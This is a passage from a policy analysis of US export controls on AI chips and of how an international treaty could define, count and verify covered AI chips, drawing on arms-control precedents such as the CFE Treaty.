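The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a percent of the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The officials evidently chose the limits to fit chips they had already decided to allow, much as the SALT negotiators had set the threshold for heavy missiles at the SS-19. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

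Memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 so useful, now has a published limit. The rule counts all traffic between the chip and its memory as memory bandwidth unless that traffic already counts as part of the chip's links, so a designer cannot leave it out of both figures. But the links have no limit, and a designer could in principle avoid the memory limit by connecting memory through them. The exporter would have to report the speed of the links, and the government could still refuse the licence.

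Several other conditions make it harder to design a chip to the new limits:

- The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.
- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received, measured in total TPP.

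Half of a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000 and memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, below both limits, and Nvidia was reportedly developing such a chip for China in 2025. Even without the first condition, a chip made only for China would have no American sales, so the 50 percent cap would allow no exports. Nvidia would have to make a chip that Americans also wanted to buy. If American customers had received 200,000 of them, Nvidia could apply to export up to 100,000.

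Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In parallel, the United States raised tariffs on semiconductors using the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). But a licence is of little use if the customer's government objects. Two days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that China was rejecting the H200.

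### Counting the computing power in a data centre

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country over the internet, without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this by setting a threshold for the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or certain other countries, or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company.

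*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit on total processing performance at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s. That would also be about 2,400 A100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total processing performance of 32 million. With a limit on the total, a customer gains nothing by renting two covered chips instead of one that is twice as powerful.

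The customer could try to spread its work over several sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total includes linked data centres, which share computing resources or workloads. Two unlinked sites with 11 million TPP each would apparently each stay under the limit. The rule also applies to chips that are already installed, so a data centre may need permission when it takes on a new customer. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

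The rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but which the government never enforced.

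### How quickly the redesigns came

| US measure | Redesigned chip | Chip first publicly reported | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 7 October 2022 | A800 | 7 November 2022 | 31 days |
| Rule of 7 October 2022 | H800 | 21 March 2023 | 165 days |
| Rule released 17 October 2023 | H20 | 9 November 2023 | 23 days |
| Rule released 17 October 2023 | RTX 4090 D | 28 December 2023 | 72 days |
| Letter of 9 April 2025 | RTX6000D | 24 May 2025 | 45 days |

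These intervals end at the first public report or announcement, not at delivery. The H20, for instance, reached customers in quantity only in 2024. Nvidia also had a head start in 2022, because the government sent it a letter on 26 August describing a limit on both performance and links between chips at roughly the A100's level. The A800 became public 73 days after that letter.

A new chip normally takes years to design, but Nvidia could move this fast because most of these products were existing chips with some parts disabled or slowed. The government took much longer to respond. It released its revision 344 days after the first report of the A800, and 517 days passed between the first report of the H20 and the letter that restricted it. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the chip still enabled AI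 work, she would control it the next day.

Some companies asked for longer delays before new rules took effect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

### The case for and against published thresholds

A published threshold applies equally to every company, and exporters can use it to classify a chip without asking anyone. If the government instead restricts a chip by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2025, the company may already have built up stock. Some companies found even the 2022 test too imprecise because the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and one warned that smaller firms would hold back legal exports because they could not tell whether the rule applied. The formula for TPP was a response to such comments.

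The usual objection to publishing a threshold is that designers can build chips to stay under it, as Nvidia did with the H20 and the RTX 4090 D. How much this matters depends on what the redesigned chip gives up. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic performance, while the H20 lost 85 percent of the H100's. The 2023 thresholds mostly achieved what the government wanted for training large models, but failed for running them because they left out memory bandwidth.

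Thresholds also become outdated. As chips improve, a fixed TPP threshold covers more products each year, including some the government never meant to restrict, and the uses of concern can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore promised to review its thresholds regularly. It can revise them at any time, but every revision so far has given Nvidia new limits that it can design chips to meet.

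Unpublished limits don't seem to stop manufacturers from redesigning chips to meet them. The government never announced its 2025 limit on memory bandwidth, but Nvidia still had a chip ready for it, because the government has to tell a manufacturer something about a limit if the manufacturer is to comply. The January 2026 conditions look more promising because they don't rely on secrecy. They tie what China can buy to what Americans buy, which a designer can't change by disabling part of a chip.

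## Writing a treaty definition of covered AI chips

Under a treaty, unlike under US export rules, each party would have to accept the same definition for its own chips and would want to check the other side's chips. No government seems to have published a draft. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American and Chinese officials would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to test advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither topic requires defining a chip. The existing drafts come from researchers and campaigners.

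### What the drafts cover

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft defines AI chips by function, as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". The term may also include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. The draft leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex.

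Most of the restrictions apply to sets of chips. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility, under monitoring. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task.

The figure of 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. The draft requires international monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and bans runs above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower figure in about a week but would need two years to reach the higher one. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think the threshold might have to come down to eight.

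The parties also need to define the unit carefully. The draft gives the H100 a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, based on its 16-bit speed, while Nvidia's 8-bit figure gives 15,832. The difference is only rounding, but the threshold is exactly 16 H100s. If the parties used the highest value, as the US export rule does, a set of 16 H100s would slightly exceed the threshold instead of equalling it.

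A version of the *Article II* definitions on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, measures clusters by computing capacity alone. Because the H20 has little computing capacity but a lot of memory, a company could keep 106 H20s outside monitoring under this version, but only 13 if the memory test also applied.

Other proposals define the hardware less exactly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from 2023, covers "advanced hardware", meaning powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above a danger threshold. It gives no figure for a single chip. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls, so its parties could start from the US definitions.

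*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify thresholds. Three of the four limit computing speed. If all three mean 16-bit operations, monitoring or licensing would start at 16 H100s in the MIRI draft, about 100 in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and about 1,000 in one by Anthony Aguirre. The paper leaves consumer graphics chips and CPUs (general-purpose processors) out of its own analysis.

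As far as is publicly known, no newer text supplies the missing annex. MIRI's May *Summary* (2026) keeps the threshold of 16, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference version of the paper in July.

### How chips differ from weapons

An inspector could tell a T-72 from a personnel carrier at a distance, but two AI chips can look the same even when one is several times faster, because the manufacturer has disabled parts of the other. Satellites can't identify single chips and can't always find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a facility with about 10,000 H100s, mostly by its cooling equipment. A facility with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling on the outside.

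A chip can also become more useful after its owner has bought it. Better training methods let a company build a more capable model with the same hardware. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, they can also get four times as many operations from a chip whose TPP has not changed.

Four chips with fast links between them can do much of the work of one chip four times as powerful, whereas four light vehicles with 25 mm cannons can't do the job of one tank with a 125 mm gun.

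Advanced AI chips are also far more numerous than the weapons the CFE Treaty allowed. Its ceilings gave the two groups of states a combined total of 157,600 tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, aircraft and helicopters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, about 128 times as many. Companies own most of these chips and use them for ordinary business.

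Nvidia has introduced a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. By contrast, the CFE parties still listed the T-34 tank more than 40 years after the Second World War.

Many countries built tanks and guns, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. This makes chips easier to control, because the parties could count them at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number and follows it from manufacture to destruction. The identity numbers would serve the same purpose as the serial numbers stamped on converted helicopters under the CFE Treaty.

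### Function plus numbers

The CFE definition of a tank combines a description with a set of figures. AI chips also have physical features that a treaty could describe. Current chips have both large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). An expert can identify both features from the design, though manufacturers may build chips differently in future.

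Scher and colleagues chose not to rely on such a description because there is no clear line between AI chips and others. They would instead monitor any large enough cluster that its owner could set up to train or run AI. This rule could cover ordinary servers. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a CPU with 128 cores, also has matrix circuits, and its TPP, calculated from Intel's published figures, is about 4,200, well above the H20's 2,368. Sixty-one of these processors would exceed 16 H100-equivalents and would fit in 31 servers in a few racks.

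The draft refers to "effective" computing capacity, so its technical body might discount CPUs, whose slower memory keeps them far below their theoretical speed on most AI work. But the parties would then need to agree on how to measure effective capacity. The START negotiators had similar trouble agreeing on what to weigh for throw-weight.

A description of the chip's structure would probably handle CPUs better. The definition still needs the figures, and the record of the A800 and H800 suggests that a chip should be covered if it exceeds any one of them.

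The parties would also have to check the figures. If a chip is on public sale, another government can buy a few and test them. If a state designs a chip and keeps it at home, the other parties would depend on that state's data or on samples chosen by inspectors, much as the CFE parties depended on each other's figures for unladen weight.

### Listed models and cut-down versions

The CFE rule that a listed type includes all its versions would work well for chips. If listing the H100 had covered every product made with the same processing silicon, the H800 and H20 would have counted from the day Nvidia announced them. The list would be short, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips. It should name the silicon rather than the product, because a company can rename a product overnight but needs years to design new silicon.

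Chips are hard to define by design because civilian and data-centre products can share one. Nvidia, for example, uses the silicon of its RTX 4090 gaming card in some data-centre cards. A treaty that listed this silicon would also cover the gaming cards, while one that listed only the data-centre products would let Nvidia's customers avoid the limits by buying gaming cards instead. The CFE negotiators faced the same problem on a much smaller scale with armoured ambulances and tractors.

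If a treaty put cut-down chips in a look-alike class, which owners would report but not count toward the limit, the other parties would at least know how many there were. The class would be a poor basis for an exemption, though, because the chips' performance adds up. Vehicles without seats for a squad can't carry one no matter how many there are, but 100,000 H20s, each with 15 percent of an H100's TPP, have the TPP of about 15,000 H100s.

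Counting cut-down chips as fractions, as the H100-equivalent does, makes more sense, but the parties would have to decide which fraction to use. An H20 is 0.15 of an H100 when measured by arithmetic performance and 1.2 when measured by memory. The first figure is more relevant to training and the second to running a finished model, so a treaty that limits both activities might use the higher one. A reporting class would suit old, weak chips better, because the parties may want to know where those chips are without spending inspectors' time on them.

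### Disabling part of a chip

Under the MIRI draft, an owner cannot remove a chip from the count by converting it. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that the owner has destroyed them under supervision. This is closer to START I's rule for submarines, which counted until their owner had cut out the missile section, than to New START's looser rules.

Several other proposals include milder measures. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would restrict the links between chips, and three would use firmware, the software built into a device, to make a chip stop working unless its owner renews a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess how easily an owner could undo these measures.

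The effort needed to undo firmware limits would be very different from the effort needed with vehicles. If a workshop needed a day to reverse the changes to one MT-LB carrier, reversing them on all 8,900 that the Soviet Union had converted would take 8,900 workshop days. With a firmware limit, most of the work goes into finding the first way around it, and the owner could then apply the same change to thousands of chips. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its own driver.

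A manufacturer can also permanently disable parts of a chip in the factory, and the other parties could have more confidence in this step if inspectors watched it and tested samples. A treaty could reasonably give these chips a lower count, while counting chips limited only by firmware at their full capacity.

Better hardware may change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security good enough to deter a competent government would take two to five years to develop. For verifying treaties, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This processor would be easier to protect than circuits spread through the chip, but anyone who defeated it would defeat the whole system.

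### Margins for new types

A treaty that froze chip performance, as the missile treaties froze some types of missile, would need a rule about how much a chip could change. The MIRI draft would restrict research into more powerful or efficient chips, so its parties would have to decide how much change to allow.

The baseline would be much more certain than it was for the SS-13 missile, because both sides could keep sealed samples of an H100 and test them whenever they disagreed. A margin of 5 or 10 percent would also be much larger than the errors in a laboratory test.

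The harder decision is what to measure. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth, so a margin on TPP alone would treat them as the same type. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice that of either chip, so it would count as a new type under any sensible margin. Margins would therefore matter mostly for revisions within one generation. They would not cover software improvements, which don't change the chip.

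### Exemptions by holder or use

The CFE Treaty exempted equipment in manufacture, in transit or awaiting export. A chip treaty would need something similar because factories ship chips every day, but if only 1 percent of the world's AI chips were in transit at any time, the exemption would cover 202,000 of them. The MIRI draft has the technical body approve each transfer and requires 14 days' notice, except in emergencies, so chips would still be counted while in transit.

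Exemptions based on who holds the chips fail for another reason. A company can use chips on another continent, whereas a tank's owner has to be near the tank to use it. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, analyst Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. The US rule of November 2026 therefore covers who receives the computing power as well as who owns the hardware, and a treaty would have to do the same.

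Governments would probably also ask to exempt chips used by their armed forces and intelligence agencies, which are the chips the other parties would worry about most. If one side assumed an exemption that the text did not contain, this could lead to a dispute like the one over the Soviet naval infantry.

Exemptions by use are more promising if they apply to a particular computing job. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could authorise training for uses such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology while the chips stayed in their monitored facility. An exemption for a "medical chip" would be much weaker, because its owner could quickly switch it to other work.

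### A purpose test behind the list

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a poison that isn't on any schedule still counts as a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one. Article I of the MIRI draft has a comparable rule. It bans developing superintelligence "by any means", so a laboratory could not defend itself by showing that its chips fell outside the annex.

It also partly solves the problem of proving intent, because the other parties may assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is aiming for superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such presumption, but it does compare the quantity of a chemical with its owner's stated purpose.

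That comparison would not help much with chips, because a company that runs chatbots could plausibly use even 100,000 H100s. A treaty would have to apply the purpose test to the work the chips do, and its definition of a chip would mainly determine where inspectors look. This is roughly how the schedules work for chemicals.

### Keeping the definition current

More than five years after signing the treaty, the CFE parties had still not updated their list of existing types. Nvidia would release two or three generations of chips in that time. The first successful proposal to change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took 600 days, which is most of the time between one generation of chips and the next.

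The MIRI draft lets its technical body change most definitions without an amendment, unless the United States or China vetoes the change. The body's director can also make an emergency change to a key threshold, but it needs both governments' approval to last more than 30 days. A government whose new chip prompted the change could therefore end it after 30 days by withholding approval.

The parties could reverse the default, as the CFE Treaty did for disarmed trainers, and count every new chip until they all agreed to exclude it. The owner would then be the one with a reason to seek a quick decision.

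A treaty would also have to adjust its thresholds as technology changes. Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but gaming cards also get faster, which is a reason to raise them. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. The RTX 5090 has about 27 percent more TPP than the RTX 4090, and at that rate gaming cards would overtake the H100 in four more generations, or about eight years. If the treaty was still in force then with the same thresholds, the computers of a few dozen gamers in one building could together count as a covered cluster.

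### An illustrative definition

The example definition below is modeled on the CFE definition of a tank. Nobody has proposed it, and the numbers only illustrate how the parts work together.

> 1. An AI chip is a processor package that can efficiently train or run AI models and in which most of the processing silicon performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A package with a TPP below 1,600 is not an AI chip.
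>
>    A chip first sold before signature is an AI chip only if it also has (a) a TPP of at least 4,800 or (b) a memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 GB/s.
>
> 2. If a chip is on the list of existing types, every chip with the same processing silicon is an AI chip, even if the maker has disabled part of it.
>
> 3. A graphics card on sale to the public counts only in a facility whose chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents.
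>
> 4. A chip first sold after signature counts if any party claims that it fits paragraph 1, until the parties agree otherwise.

The figures for the Xeon and the V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2017, come from the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | Figure (a) | Counts |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Figure (b) | Counts |
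| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 1.0 TB/s | Figure (a), then paragraph 3 | Counts only in a large facility |
| Xeon 6980P (server CPU) | about 4,200 | 0.8 TB/s | Description in paragraph 1 | Not an AI chip |
| V100 | 2,000 | 0.9 TB/s | Below both figures | Not an AI chip |

The H20 would also count under paragraph 2, because it reportedly has the H100's silicon. That paragraph matters more for the RTX 4090 D, which is 2 percent below figure (a) and has slow memory. To cover the RTX 4090 D, the parties would only have to list the RTX 4090.

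Under paragraph 3, a shop or a games café could have 47 RTX 4090s and none of them would count, as long as it had no other AI chips. If it got one more, all 48 would count. Inspectors would need to know about the 48th card, and sales records might be their only way to find out.

The Xeon is below both figures too, but the description would exclude it even if Intel added enough cores to pass 4,800, because much of a CPU's silicon does other work. The description could lead to disputes as manufacturers give more of their CPUs' silicon to matrix circuits, or put a CPU and an AI processor in the same package.

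The V100 fits the description because Nvidia built it partly for AI. Only the figures for older chips exclude it, so a new chip with the same performance would count. Treating old and new chips differently is as arbitrary as the CFE rule on wheeled tanks, which applied only to vehicles that entered service after 1990. It serves a similar purpose, sparing the parties from having to track down old equipment of limited value. But 127 V100s match 16 H100s in TPP, so the parties might want owners to report their V100s.

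The definition sets a minimum TPP of 1,600 to exclude phones and laptops, which also run small AI models. This leaves a gap, because enough chips just below 1,600 would equal the computing power of any covered cluster. Without the minimum, though, the treaty would cover hundreds of millions of personal devices, which no inspectorate could handle.

### The case against counting chips

Some American critics think no definition would be good enough. Before a Trump–Xi summit, the Washington think tank R Street argued that the United States and China should talk about AI without signing an agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* states that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could limit battleships by their displacement, but no count of a model's parameters tracks what it can do. R Street also thinks permitted AI research can't be distinguished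 from research that would break a treaty.

The remark about parameters is correct, but the drafts count chips and training operations instead, which are much closer to tonnage. Tonnage was also a rough measure. It didn't account for how well a ship's crew could shoot, but it was useful because navies could agree on how to calculate it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for their own numerical limits.

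The comparison does expose a weakness in a fixed limit on AI training, though. Better gunnery methods did not make a 35,000-ton battleship equal to a 70,000-ton one, but Scher and colleagues expect AI models trained at their limit to become more capable over time, potentially much more. They want to restrict research partly for that reason. Without such restrictions, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit and bringing more of their existing hardware under monitoring. The naval powers accepted one painful round of scrapping in 1922, but governments seem unlikely to agree to something similar every few years.

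In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to counting and capping altogether. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology whose inputs, such as processor hours, engineers and electricity, are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

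The claim about ceilings is too strong for processors. The US rule of November 2026 sets a ceiling for data centres with Chinese customers, and exporters have to work with it. However, the US government enforces that rule through its own licences, so the rule does not show that the US and China could verify each other's compliance with a ceiling. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

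R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. That treaty had no inspectors, so it is weak evidence against a treaty that has them. The Washington treaty is the more worrying precedent, because Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must help the others make sure it can't go on to build superintelligence, but a state that has decided to leave would have little reason to help.

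The critics' doubts about verification are strongest for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips and those in declared facilities. But they estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner, and they can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even 10,000 would be more than 600 times the threshold in the MIRI draft.
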